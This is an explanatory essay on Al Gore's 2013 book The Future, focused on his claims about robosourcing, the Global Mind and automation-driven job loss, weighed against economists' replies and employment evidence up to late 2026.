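# Al Gore's The Future (2013) on automation, "robosourcing" and the "Global Mind"

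## The book and its six drivers of change

*The Future: Six Drivers of Global Change* is a book by Al Gore, who was vice president of the United States from 1993 to 2001 and shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize for work on climate change. Random House published it on 29 January 2013. It has 558 pages, about a quarter of them notes. By early March it was number four on the New York Times bestseller list, Gore said in Science Friday's radio interview *Al Gore Envisions 'The Future'* (2013). One of the six chapters is about climate. The first two, on the world economy and the internet, contain Gore's main claims about intelligent machines. He argues that these machines may be removing jobs faster than the economy creates new ones, and that the network connecting them to people could either revive democracy or be used for surveillance.

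### How Gore came to write it

Gore (2013) traces *The Future* to a trip eight years earlier, when someone asked him, "What are the drivers of global change?" He gave a few familiar answers, but on the long flight home the next day he found them inadequate and started typing an outline. *Al Gore's Grim Prophecy*, an interview on Gore's website, places the exchange in Switzerland and describes how he kept reading and working what he read into new outlines. He eventually moved the furniture out of his living room, put up whiteboards all around it and directed a research project that produced 15,000 pages. Meanwhile, Generation Investment Management, an investment firm Gore co-founded, used the outlines as one of many inputs to its investment model, which encouraged him to continue.

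Gore's interest in the future was much older than the question. He won a seat in the House of Representatives in 1976, and in his second term he became chair of the Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future, a bipartisan group that met regularly with scientists and forecasters. The visitor who perhaps impressed him most was the chemist Ilya Prigogine, who had found that an open system, one that energy flows into and out of, can break down and then reorganize itself at a higher level of complexity. Gore applies this idea to information. As more of it flowed through the internet, newspapers went bankrupt and bookstores closed, and thousands of new kinds of business formed in their place. This is why he presents each of the six drivers as an "emergence". Prigogine's work was about energy, though, so applying it to newspapers is only an analogy.

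Gore thinks some trends have such a long and well-understood record that one can safely extend them, and his first example is the improvement of computer chips. Other changes, in his view, are hard to predict because they build up unseen and then arrive all at once. His claims about chips and networks mostly extend well-understood trends, but his claims about jobs and democracy are less safe because they depend on an old pattern ending.

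The six drivers are the merging of national economies into one; a worldwide digital network; a shift of power from West to East and from governments to private actors and markets; unsustainable growth in population, consumption and pollution; new technologies for altering living things and materials; and a changed relationship between human civilization and the Earth's climate and ecosystems. Gore argues that together they make the coming period different in kind, not degree, from any earlier one.

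### Four terms

Earth Inc. is Gore's name for the world economy once it works as one integrated whole, with a new relation to labor, capital and governments. Capital in such an economy goes wherever the return is highest, which usually means low wages, cheap transport and light taxes. The journalist Misha Glenny explains the term this way in *The Future*, a largely admiring review in The Irish Times. Glenny also quotes Gore's boldest statement of the idea, that national policies and established economic theories "are now irrelevant" in such an economy. This claim is hard to reconcile with the national policies that Gore himself proposes and evidently expects to work. In the part of the conclusion that Salon (2013) reprinted, he asks for taxes on carbon dioxide, border charges on goods from countries without such taxes, and more public spending on health care and education.

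Robosourcing means handing work over to intelligent, connected machines. Gore modeled the word on "outsourcing", which means handing work to people in other countries. It covers more than factory robots. The St. Louis Beacon (2013) reported that Gore told an audience near St. Louis that the trend was already reaching accountants and lawyers.

The Global Mind is the internet together with everything connected to it: people, devices, sensors, databases and thinking machines. One of Gore's examples, which the Australian Book Review picked out, is a herd of Swiss cows with internet-connected sensors that track when the animals are ready to breed. *Al Gore on How the Internet is Changing the Way We Think*, an excerpt from the chapter, traces the metaphor's history. Nathaniel Hawthorne wrote in 1851 that the telegraph had made the globe "a vast brain", and H. G. Wells later proposed a "world brain"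 to hold all the world's information. Gore credits the phrase "Global Mind" itself to the theologian Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. He leaves open whether the network literally thinks, but he insists that people now use it as an extension of their own brains. He cites experiments in which people who expected to find a list of facts online later remembered less of it than people who did not.

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century for fear of losing their work. Economists use "Luddite fallacy" for the belief that labor-saving technology lowers total employment, and most of them think that belief is mistaken. *The Paradox of Abundance*, a chapter on automation and jobs, gives the usual reason, which is that people who expect productivity to destroy jobs assume there is only a finite amount of work to do. It calls this the "lump of labor"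 fallacy. As Freeland (2013) points out in *Technology, the Economy and Pool Cleaning*, Gore accepts that the Luddites were wrong about their own century. He doubts that the same is true of this century.

At a technology company in Massachusetts, apparently in early 2019, Gore said that "the Luddite Fallacy may no longer be true". Taken literally, that would mean machines do not reduce employment, which is the opposite of his point. He meant that the old fear of machines destroying jobs may no longer be a fallacy. Xconomy's *Al Gore* made sense of the remark by reversing the definition, so that the fallacy became the assumption that technology creates as many jobs as it takes. An earlier report, SmartBrief's *Al Gore at #SXSW*, correctly defines the fallacy as the idea that technology can destroy more jobs than it creates, and says Gore thought this idea might prove true.

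### How the two chapters fit together

Gore writes that the future will depend on a struggle between the "raw imperatives" of Earth Inc., the subject of the first chapter, and the "vast potential" of the Global Mind, the subject of the second. In the interview on his website, he said the global economy has so much momentum that people can hardly choose to soften its effects or correct its distortions. He said the Global Mind gives them a chance to "reason together" again and then act on what they decide.

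Gore places his hope in a communications network rather than the market because he thinks democratic argument among people with different experience can produce judgments that prices do not contain. Markets have no equal at matching supply with demand, he writes in the introduction, but the information in them is "just numbers". He thinks television damaged democratic argument in the United States because airtime is expensive and viewers cannot answer back. The internet lets individuals speak again, so in *The Future* he calls the network "the greatest source of hope" that democratic decision making can recover in time.

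Gore also draws a parallel between the two subjects. Just as companies have become more productive by handing work to other countries and to machines, individuals are becoming more productive by connecting their thoughts to computers and databases all over the world. Outsourcing and robosourcing form a positive feedback loop, in which growth in either encourages growth in the other, and Gore sees the same pattern in the spread of computing power and the growing number of people online.

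In the second loop, cheaper and more plentiful computing brings more people onto the network, which makes it worth building more computing. The first loop is less obvious. One plausible mechanism is that a company has to break a job into clear, separate steps before it can send the job abroad, and a job in that form is also easier to give to a machine. Competition could also contribute, because a factory that faces cheaper foreign labor has a stronger reason to automate. But outsourcing and robosourcing can also work against each other. A machine that does a job cheaply at home removes the reason for sending it overseas, so more robosourcing may at some point mean less outsourcing. This makes little difference to the worker who held the job, but it matters a good deal to a country that depends on outsourced work.

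The parallel does not extend to who benefits. A person who looks something up online keeps the benefit of the search, but when a company robosources a job, the company and its customers benefit, and the person who used to do the work may get nothing. Gore sets the two chapters against each other for this reason. Yet the intelligent machines that take over work in Earth Inc. are, by his own definition, parts of the Global Mind. The two sides of the struggle are therefore hard to separate, since any improvement in the network that helps citizens reason together is likely to help companies do without employees as well.

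### Gore's business roles

Gore had a stake in both subjects. When Apple (2003) announced him as a new director in March 2003, he was already a senior adviser to Google. He was still on Apple's board when the book came out, and the company had asked shareholders to re-elect him that February, according to The Next Web's *Apple wants 8 board members re-elected* (2012). He was also a senior partner at Kleiner Perkins Caufield & Byers, a leading Silicon Valley venture capital firm. An Internet Hall of Fame biography from shortly before the book lists all three positions, and a Rappler interview some time after it still described him as a Google adviser and Apple director.

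A former Kleiner Perkins employee told Financial Advisor that Gore took an active part in the firm's investment decisions. Twelve days before the book's publication, a regulatory filing showed that Gore had used his options as an Apple director to buy 59,000 of the company's shares, worth over $29.6 million, for $441,000, according to iClarified's *Al Gore Buys $29.6 Million Worth of Apple Stock for $441,000* (2013).

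The text gives little sign that Gore goes easy on these companies. He condemns online business built on tracking people as "exploitive and unacceptable" and wants new privacy laws, which would bind Google among others. If his position influenced the book, it more likely affected what he writes about how quickly machines will catch up with people. People who sit on technology boards and pick technology investments spend their days among others who believe that the technology will work, and soon.

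### Reception

Kirkus Reviews gave *The Future* a star, its mark for books of special merit, and called it "provocative, smart, densely argued". The publisher's page carries endorsements from several prominent people, including Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and, less predictably, the supply-side economist Arthur Laffer.

The New York Times critic Michiko Kakutani was less enthusiastic. In *The world according to Mr Gore*, she found Gore most convincing when he stopped editorializing and analyzed how changes in technology, politics and the environment triggered one another. She thought other writers had covered American politics and economics more persuasively. Her main complaint was that, apart from some familiar climate policies, Gore offered few practical ideas for the problems he described. This is too sweeping, since the book's conclusion contains a long list of proposals,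 from Senate rules to the education of girls. The complaint is close to fair on employment, where Gore mainly proposes that governments create more public goods, such as health care and education, and the conclusion covers this in a few sentences.

In *The Future, By Al Gore*, the economist Diane Coyle (2013) was "wholly in sympathy" with Gore's belief that modern societies are living on environmental credit, and she called most of his proposals hugely sensible. She also found the book a bit dull because Gore had tried to fit in everything he had ever read. She wished he had explained how to get voters to accept sacrifices, the subject a former vice president was best placed to address. Reasonable people would agree with the proposals, she wrote, but nobody knew who would carry them out, or how.

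Conservative reviewers disputed Gore's history. James Srodes, in The Washington Times (2013), called him an "intellectual court jester" and objected that trade between distant peoples began when one tribe first met another with something to sell. American Thinker's *Al Gore, Futurist* (2013) similarly argued that the printing press, railroads, automobiles and television had been just as wrenching, and that robosourcing was "hardly new". The criticism has some merit, because Gore's claim that the present differs in kind from every earlier upheaval is the least supported part of the introduction, and his argument about jobs depends heavily on it.

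Srodes's reading of the second chapter is less convincing. He took Gore to be unsettled by the internet because it lets ordinary people make their opinions known and so weakens the control of elites. In his introduction, Gore instead presents the internet as the best hope of breaking money's hold on politics.

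## Gore's argument that intelligent machines may reduce total employment, and the economists' reply

Machines have replaced human labor for more than two centuries, yet the number of jobs has grown. Gore thinks this pattern may now break because earlier machines mostly took over physical work, leaving people free to earn a living with their minds, while the new ones take over mental work too. In his introduction, excerpted in Science Friday's *What Are the Drivers of Global Change?*, he writes that the smartest machines already outdo people at "a growing list of discrete mental tasks" and may soon surpass them in kinds of intelligence that everyone had assumed only humans would have.

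### From lost jobs to weak demand

Farming is the standard example of displaced workers moving into new kinds of jobs. *The Future 1.0* (2013), a reader's blog post, reports Gore's figures that agriculture employed 90 percent of the American labor force in 1776 and 2 percent in 1993. Displaced farm workers and their descendants went into factories, and later into offices and services, where there was plenty of work that machines could not yet do. If software can also do office and service work, there may be no comparable source of jobs for displaced workers.

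According to the same post, Gore also sees a strong trend toward robosourcing in the countries that receive outsourced work, so he does not think the jobs are simply moving abroad. A job that leaves Ohio for a cheaper country may be automated there a few years later.

In Glenny's summary, Gore next argues that the money companies save through outsourcing and robosourcing widens inequality instead of narrowing it. Gore measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 100 when one person has all of it. According to Frank Lock, a teacher who reviewed the book for the American Physical Society (APS), Gore reports that the coefficient for the United States rose from 35 to 45 in a quarter of a century. Tax cuts, weaker unions and foreign trade could all have contributed to that rise, so it is weak evidence of how much machines contributed.

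Inequality then weakens demand. Rich households save more of each extra dollar than poor ones do, so when income shifts from wages to profits, people buy less and hiring slows further. In the book's conclusion, reprinted in Salon, Gore writes that robosourcing and outsourcing are "systematically eliminating private employment opportunities at a rapid pace", and that sustainable growth therefore depends on restoring demand.

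### Robot reporters and "meta-journalists"

Gore's most detailed example of a machine doing mental work is the software of Narrative Science, a Chicago company founded by two directors of a Northwestern University laboratory. The software turned statistics from sporting events, financial reports and government studies into articles for newspapers and magazines. Its output included previews of companies' quarterly earnings, according to Prospect. The chief executive, Stuart Frankel, told Gore that the few human writers on the staff had become "meta-journalists", who designed the templates, frames and angles into which the algorithm put the data. Daniel Pink, who worked for Gore in the 1990s, quotes Gore's passage on the company in *Anything you can do, I can do meta*.

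A meta-journalist might write the outline of a story about a team that comes from behind to win. The software can then use that outline for every such game, in every league, for years. The company needs more writers when it enters a new subject, but hardly any more when it publishes ten times as many stories. Pink wondered whether everyone would end up as a meta-journalist, meta-physician or meta-teacher, but an economy may not need very many of them.

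The example is weak evidence of job losses, though. Gore's informants were a founder and the chief executive of the company, and the passage mentions no newspaper that dismissed a reporter. Some of the software's stories may have covered games that no editor would have paid a reporter to attend. The example is better evidence that machines could do some kinds of work, such as writing, that had seemed especially hard to automate. Martin Ford uses the company's Quill software to make this point in *Rise of the Robots* (2015).

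High-speed trading also transfers decisions from people to machines, but Gore treats it as a danger to markets and does not count the trading jobs lost. He told Science Friday that computers made 60 percent of trades on the New York and London exchanges, too fast for anyone to work out what was going wrong while it happened.

### The economists' reply

Economists who reject the Luddite view point out that a labor-saving machine also saves money. People spend part of that money on more of the same product, which has become cheaper, and the rest on other things, including new products.

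Suppose a factory employs 100 people, each of whom makes ten units a day. The units sell for $10 each and all the revenue goes to wages, so each worker earns $100 a day. A new machine lets each worker make 20 units, and competition cuts the price to $5. The number of workers the factory now needs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. At an elasticity of 0.5, a price cut of 1 percent raises sales by about half a percent. If the elasticity is constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2 to the power of the elasticity.

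| Price elasticity | Units sold per day | Workers in the industry | Spending on the product | Change in jobs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 | $7,071 | +29 |
| 1.0 | 2,000 | 100 | $10,000 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 141 | $14,142 | −41 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the industry loses 29 jobs. But customers now spend $2,929 a day less on its product, and if they spend that money in industries where $100 also supports one worker, those industries hire 29 people. At 1.5, the industry gains 41 workers and the rest of the economy loses 41. Total employment is 100 in every row, so on these assumptions the elasticity affects where people work but not how many have jobs.

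Food is close to the first row, because people do not eat much more bread when it gets cheaper. Legal work, one of Gore's examples, may be closer to the last. Software that searches documents for evidence has become a billion-dollar business since the late 1990s. Yet according to an article reposted by ComplexDiscovery, the United States had added more than 50,000 paralegals and legal-support workers and a quarter of a million lawyers since 2000. Cheaper searching may have led lawyers to search more. But the profession might also have grown for unrelated reasons, and finding documents is only a small part of a lawyer's work.

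The economists' claim that new kinds of work will appear is the hardest part of their reply to demonstrate in advance. An article from the Aspen Institute lists ethical hackers, pet psychologists and nutrition coaches, along with more than 600,000 people who earn a living by selling on Amazon and eBay. Few people would have predicted any of these jobs in 1980. *Cyber Republic*, a book excerpt published by PopMatters, explains why forecasts tend to be pessimistic. Inventors usually build a machine to cut an existing cost, so the jobs at risk are easy to see, while the work the machine will make possible is still unknown. This is a serious problem for Gore, because nearly all his examples are of jobs visibly at risk.

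Similar fears have been wrong before. According to The New York Review of Books, President Franklin Roosevelt warned in 1935 that the economy might never reabsorb the workers displaced by machines. Unemployment fell from nearly 24 percent in 1932 to below 5 percent a decade later, but by then the government was hiring soldiers and buying weapons on an enormous scale. The episode counts against Roosevelt's fear, but it gives some support to Gore's belief that public spending can restore demand.

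### Where the two sides part

The Aspen Institute article argues that if technology reduced the number of jobs, "we would all be out of work by now". Gore could agree with that about the past, but he disagrees with the economists about whether people will keep an advantage in enough new tasks once machines can do mental work.

In the first row of the table, customers have $2,929 a day to spend on other things. If they spend it on goods made mostly by machines, in industries where $400 of sales supports one worker, the money creates about seven jobs instead of 29, and total employment falls from 100 to 78. The other $300 of each $400 goes to the owners of the machines. The missing jobs come back if the owners spend that money on things that people make or do, but may not if they save it or buy more machine-made goods.

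Economists answer the saving problem by pointing out that savings finance investment, and that a central bank can cut interest rates until spending recovers. This answer was weaker than usual when *The Future* came out, because American interest rates were already close to zero. But those rates were low because of the 2008 financial crisis, which is also an obvious explanation for the weak job market that worried Gore. Production had recovered faster than employment since 2008, and Gore took this as a sign that something had changed, but only a few years after a crash, it is hard to separate the effects of automation from those of the recession.

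A deeper reply is the theory of comparative advantage. Even if machines were better than people at everything, people would still have work as long as there were too few machines to do it all, because it would be most efficient to use the machines where their advantage was largest. That work might not pay well, since employers won't pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job, and that cost keeps falling. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which could still pull carts after the tractor and the truck arrived but cost more to feed than their work was worth.

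Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, made a related point at Davos around the time the book appeared. He said economists like to explain that "the system will equilibrate at full employment", but it might do so by having people specialize in cleaning different ends of rich people's swimming pools. Gore's case is stronger if the harm is to wages. Wages can fall a long way while the number of jobs holds steady, and his argument about inequality and demand would still hold.

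### Earlier versions of the argument

Ford (2009), a software entrepreneur, made much of this case four years before Gore in *The Lights in the Tunnel*, written during the recession. He asks readers to imagine that machines can do perhaps half the jobs of "average" people, such as truck drivers, shop assistants and office workers, and that the people who held them cannot find new ones. Ford argues that each company gains by cutting its own wage bill, but because customers spend their wages, all companies lose buyers when every company does the same. He writes that jobs are the main way an economy distributes purchasing power to the people who consume what it produces. He thought machines might approach the necessary level of specialized ability "within a decade or two", and found that most economists considered permanent mass unemployment almost unthinkable.

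In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT made the more moderate argument that technology was advancing faster than workers and institutions could adapt, so the economy could grow while the typical worker fell behind. Digital tools let a very skilled person serve millions of customers, which greatly rewards a few people and puts pressure on everyone who does the same work slightly less well. They mainly recommended better education and new businesses that combine people with machines.

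Gore adds little to the economics, because Ford had already described the loss of demand and had written about offshoring alongside automation. Gore's contribution is mostly political. He argues that the people who profit from Earth Inc. use some of the money to influence elections and legislation, and so can block policies that would share the gains. He also reached a much larger audience than Ford had and proposed a different remedy.

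### Public goods as the remedy

Creating the public goods that Gore wants from governments would employ people directly, and their wages would give private companies more customers. In a review of the book, the futurist Hazel Henderson (2013), who had known Gore since the 1970s, agreed with his diagnosis but thought his proposal left too much out. She mentioned cash payments to poor families, as in Mexico and Brazil; employee-owned companies; and the guaranteed minimum income that the United States experimented with under President Nixon. These would support demand without requiring the government to find everyone a job.

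Gore discussed the book with the Wall Street Journal columnist Walt Mossberg at the SXSW festival in Austin, Texas, on 9 March 2013, an event covered in Dice's *SXSW Al Gore Talks Surveillance Culture Spider Goats* (2013). SmartBrief reported that he expected outsourcing and robosourcing to keep accelerating but called a net loss of jobs only a possibility, a more cautious position than the book's conclusion.

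By the time of his Massachusetts talk about the Luddite fallacy, Gore sounded surer and cited "early evidence" from the previous five years. The host was Desktop Metal, a maker of metal 3D printers in which Kleiner Perkins had invested. The talk took place in early 2019, judging by Xconomy's report, which mentions a $160 million funding round that the company had closed that January. Gore also said of a guaranteed income, "I don't know how I feel about that." If automation eliminated jobs in many industries at once, he preferred to pay people for work that "desperately needs to be done", such as health care, child care and environmental cleanup, with wages funded by "new sources of revenue".

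Gore did not specify where the money would come from. In the example above, hiring the 22 people left without jobs at their old wage would cost about $2,200 a day, almost exactly what the owners of the machines now receive. The real cost would be lower, since the new public workers' spending would create some private jobs, but the owners' profits are still the obvious source of the money. By Gore's own account of Earth Inc., those profits are hard to tax because capital moves to wherever taxes are light. His best-known tax proposal, a carbon tax, would not help much either, because he suggests returning the revenue to the public or using it to cut other taxes, such as payroll taxes. A lower payroll tax would make people slightly cheaper to hire, but it would leave nothing for public jobs.

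Machines could also take over the public work. Gore wants digital tools to reduce the cost of medicine, and APS's reviewer notes that he calls Khan Academy, which offers free lessons online, an "exciting and innovative breakthrough". One recorded lesson can serve millions of pupils, much as one template can serve thousands of news stories. A government could still employ people, but it would then be paying for employment more than for the service. In *Rise of the Robots*, Ford retells a story about the economist Milton Friedman, who saw laborers digging with shovels at a public works site in Asia and asked why there were no bulldozers. When an official explained that it was a jobs program, Friedman asked why the workers weren't given spoons instead.

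The joke works because a ditch is the same whoever digs it. But many patients and parents want a person to do the nursing or child care. Gore's remedy is most convincing for this kind of work, and less so for environmental cleanup, where hardly anyone minds whether a person or a machine removes the waste.

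## What has happened to machines and jobs since 2013

Gore's forecast about thinking machines has held up much better than his warning about jobs. He wrote in the introduction, excerpted by Science Friday, that machines "may soon surpass us" in kinds of intelligence once thought uniquely human, and by late 2026 they had surpassed humans in several. American unemployment halved over the same years.

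### What the machines can do now

Gore's best example of a machine doing mental work was Narrative Science's software, which needed people to write its templates. Chatbots now write fluently on almost any subject without templates. Programming has changed just as much. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) notes that AI systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems on SWE-Bench, a widely used test of software engineering, in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. By late 2026, models often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

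Mathematics fits Gore's wording even better, because few abilities seem more distinctively human than coming up with new mathematical ideas. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

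Gore set no date for any of this, so his forecast could hardly be proved wrong. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took more of a risk in 1999 by predicting human-level machine intelligence by 2029. Worth's *The Accelerationist and the Steward*, which compares the two men, says that the consensus at a Stanford conference on Kurzweil's claim was that such intelligence would take a hundred years. Gore's "soon" looks better than that consensus.

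Machines that can do a job do not necessarily replace the people who have it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that by October 2026, AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

### What experts expected in 2014

A year after the book came out, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked internet experts and keen users whether AI and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Between late November 2013 and early January 2014, 1,896 people answered. Pew reported that 48 percent said yes and 52 percent said no. Elon University's *The 2014 Survey* (2014) has the written answers. The respondents were not a random sample, and few were labor economists.

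Jason Pontin, then editor in chief of MIT Technology Review, answered yes for much the same reason as Gore. He knew of no economic law that guaranteed replacements for the jobs technology eliminated. He also called AI "a long disappointment", which suggests that Gore's forecast about machines still seemed bold. Vint Cerf of Google answered no, because technology had always created more jobs than it destroyed and somebody would have to make and service the new devices. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, expected machines to reduce work but thought a shorter working week would spread the remaining work among the same number of people.

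The forecaster Paul Saffo also answered no, but he warned people to worry less about losing a job than about "the job you will never be offered" because it was designed for a machine from the start. This loss is hard to see because nobody gets laid off, and it would fall mostly on people looking for their first job.

### Employment since 2013

The US unemployment rate was about 8 percent in January 2013, when the book came out. In November 2026 it was 4.0 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics report *The Employment Situation* (2026). Some 163.6 million people had jobs, about 20 million more than when the book came out.

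The employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 ("prime-age" workers) is a better check on Gore. It leaves out most students and retired people, so an aging population does not pull it down. Unlike the unemployment rate, it does not improve when jobless people give up looking for work. It rose from just under 76 percent in January 2013 to 80.70 percent in November 2026, according to Guy Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026).

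Much of that rise was a recovery from the financial crisis, since the rate had been about 80 percent just before it. Comparing with 2013 therefore makes the economy look a little better than it should. When Gore wrote, it was still unclear whether hiring would recover. He took slow hiring after 2008 as a sign that machines had changed the labor market, but the jobs came back.

The November 2026 jobs report shows how much room there is to argue over one month's totals. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000, yet unemployment fell. Elise Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, said it fell for the "wrong" reasons, because workers had left the labor force. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, noted that the labor force had shrunk by a million in a year. That decline would support Gore's argument if machines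 had discouraged a million people from looking for work.

Berger thinks the labor force probably did not shrink, and that the apparent fall comes from how the statistics are compiled. The Bureau adopts new population estimates every January but does not correct the earlier months, which leaves a break in the series. In an experimental version without the break, the labor force grew by 337,000, which is still slow. When so few new workers arrive, the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady, so weak job growth is not in itself a sign of automation. The prime-age rate did not change in November.

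The totals also don't show how many jobs there would have been without the machines. Automation may have removed millions of jobs while growth elsewhere added more. Employment in financial activities, for example, has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Banks and insurers do a lot of paperwork that software now handles well, but they also cut staff for many other reasons.

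Some of the new jobs are the kind Gore recommended. Over the 12 months before November 2026, employers added an average of 67,000 jobs a month, 30,000 of them in health care. Gore wanted governments to pay for more of this work, and in the United States they already pay for a lot of it through Medicare and Medicaid. Manufacturing has gained 117,000 jobs since December 2025, which Rainey partly credits to the enormous investment in AI. This supports Cerf's point about making the devices, at least while the investment lasts.

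Varian's mechanism has not been needed. The average private-sector working week was 34.4 hours in November, about what it was in early 2013.

The data on pay support Gore slightly more. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.0 percent over the year and prices by about 3.7 percent, so an hour's work bought less than it had a year earlier. But prices can rise faster than wages for reasons unrelated to machines, and one year of data is weak evidence about a trend that Gore expected to last for decades.

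### Industrial robots

To isolate the effect of machines, economists compare places, occupations or people more exposed to a technology with those less exposed. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 722 local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. A town that made cars was much more exposed to industrial robots than one that made furniture, because carmakers bought far more of them.

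A factory might buy robots because it is already struggling, which would make robots appear to cause job losses that had other causes. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore estimated each place's exposure to robots from how quickly its industries had adopted them in Europe. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 percent.

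This is good evidence that machines can reduce employment in the places that install them, rather than just move it around. The national effect is harder to know, because cheaper cars leave people elsewhere with more money to spend. It was also small. The country added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period, so the employment rate fell by about 0.2 percentage points as a result, while the prime-age rate has risen by almost five points since Gore's book. These robots did physical work, and Gore thought the economy had always survived that kind of automation.

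### Young workers and AI

Software that does mental work spread widely only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The best-known evidence that it has reduced hiring comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote *Race Against the Machine*, and his colleagues. They used monthly payroll records for millions of Americans from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could do. In the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell 6 percent between late 2022 and September 2025. Employment of older workers in those occupations rose 6 to 9 percent.

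Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and higher rates also discourage hiring. To separate this effect from that of AI, the team compared workers within the same company in the same month. If a company cuts hiring by a tenth because borrowing has become expensive, and the cut affects its young programmers and young maintenance staff equally, comparing the two groups cancels it out. After this adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs had still fallen 16 percent relative to those in the least exposed. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment of young workers grew in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them do tasks better.

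The comparison would not account for a shock that hit programmers in particular. Technology companies hired heavily when interest rates were low, and many then had more programmers than they wanted. But the results hold when the team leaves out technology firms, so this over-hiring cannot be the whole explanation.

The timing is harder to explain, because the decline began in late 2022 and early 2023, when ChatGPT was only months old and few companies could have reorganized around it. Even in late 2024, only 9 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI for work every day, according to a survey the paper cites. It seems likely that something else started the decline and AI later added to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that other factors may have contributed. Their figures come from the November 2025 version of the paper, which they revised in August 2026.

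A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), also reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points, and earnings by 13 percent, among new graduates in the majors most exposed to AI. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

That seems to conflict with the payroll study, which found little difference in salaries, but the two findings cover different groups. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop lowers the average pay of computer science majors but not of programmers, because the graduate is no longer counted as one. Oscar Gandy, a communications scholar who answered yes in 2014, said he would count being "replaced with lower paying jobs" as displacement. By that definition, the graduate in the shop has been displaced, though no employment total would show it.

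### Studies that found little or no effect

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for the same damage in the government's monthly household survey and did not find it. They examined June, July and August 2026 because graduates' unemployment is highest in summer and 2026 might be the first year with enough AI use at work to matter. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

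The two results about graduates can both be true. If the most exposed majors account for a fifth of graduates, a 5-point drop in their employment rate lowers the rate for all graduates by only one point, which is easy to miss in a survey. Graduates who work in shops also don't count as unemployed.

Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation could be done remotely. If an employee can do a job from home, someone in another country can often do it for less. Some of what looks like robosourcing may therefore be what Gore called outsourcing, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results for jobs that people cannot do remotely.

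Denmark has better records, which let Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard link survey answers to official data on earnings and hours. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including programmers, journalists and teachers, in late 2023 and late 2024. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) reported that chatbots had changed neither earnings nor hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Workers said chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their time, or little more than an hour in a 37-hour week, which gave employers little scope to cut jobs.

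The Danish data end in 2024, before AI could carry out long tasks on its own. They are also more useful for studying people who have jobs than people whom nobody hired, and Saffo's warning was about the second group. Employers and unions also set pay differently in Denmark than in the United States, so Danish data alone cannot establish how AI affects American workers.

The Budget Lab at Yale tracked how quickly the mix of occupations changes across the whole American workforce. If AI were destroying some kinds of work and creating others, that mix would shift. In October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, the Lab found that the mix was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived, and that some of the change had started before ChatGPT. EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, a July 2026 interview with the economist Jed Kolko, started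 from the same puzzle, that AI's effects were visible in share prices, investment and demand for electricity but "not very much in labor markets".

One reason may be that people still use AI less than its abilities would suggest. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed American workers about their tasks and called adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do. In the survey, scores for how exposed a job is to AI explained only some of the differences in who used it. Any study that relies on such scores may therefore count people as affected by a tool they have never used.

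AI has probably made it harder for some young Americans to start a career in programming, customer service and similar work. How much harder is uncertain, and the effect is too small to see in national employment. The harm is also narrower than the one Gore predicted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that overall employment was still growing robustly while employment among young programmers fell. But because adoption is still shallow, most of the effect of machines that can already do this work may be yet to come.

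### Gore on AI in 2026

Gore's comments on AI in 2026 were mainly about electricity. In a May interview with Inside Climate News, *20 Years After 'An Inconvenient Truth,' Al Gore Grapples*, he called the AI revolution "unlike any scientific revolution in prior history", much as he had said of the six drivers in 2013. He considered the energy use of data centers a cause for "deep concern, but not panic", and preferred to encourage developers to build renewable power next to their data centers rather than ban new ones. He also sympathized with residents near Birmingham, Alabama, who were fighting a proposed data center that would use as much electricity as a million homes.

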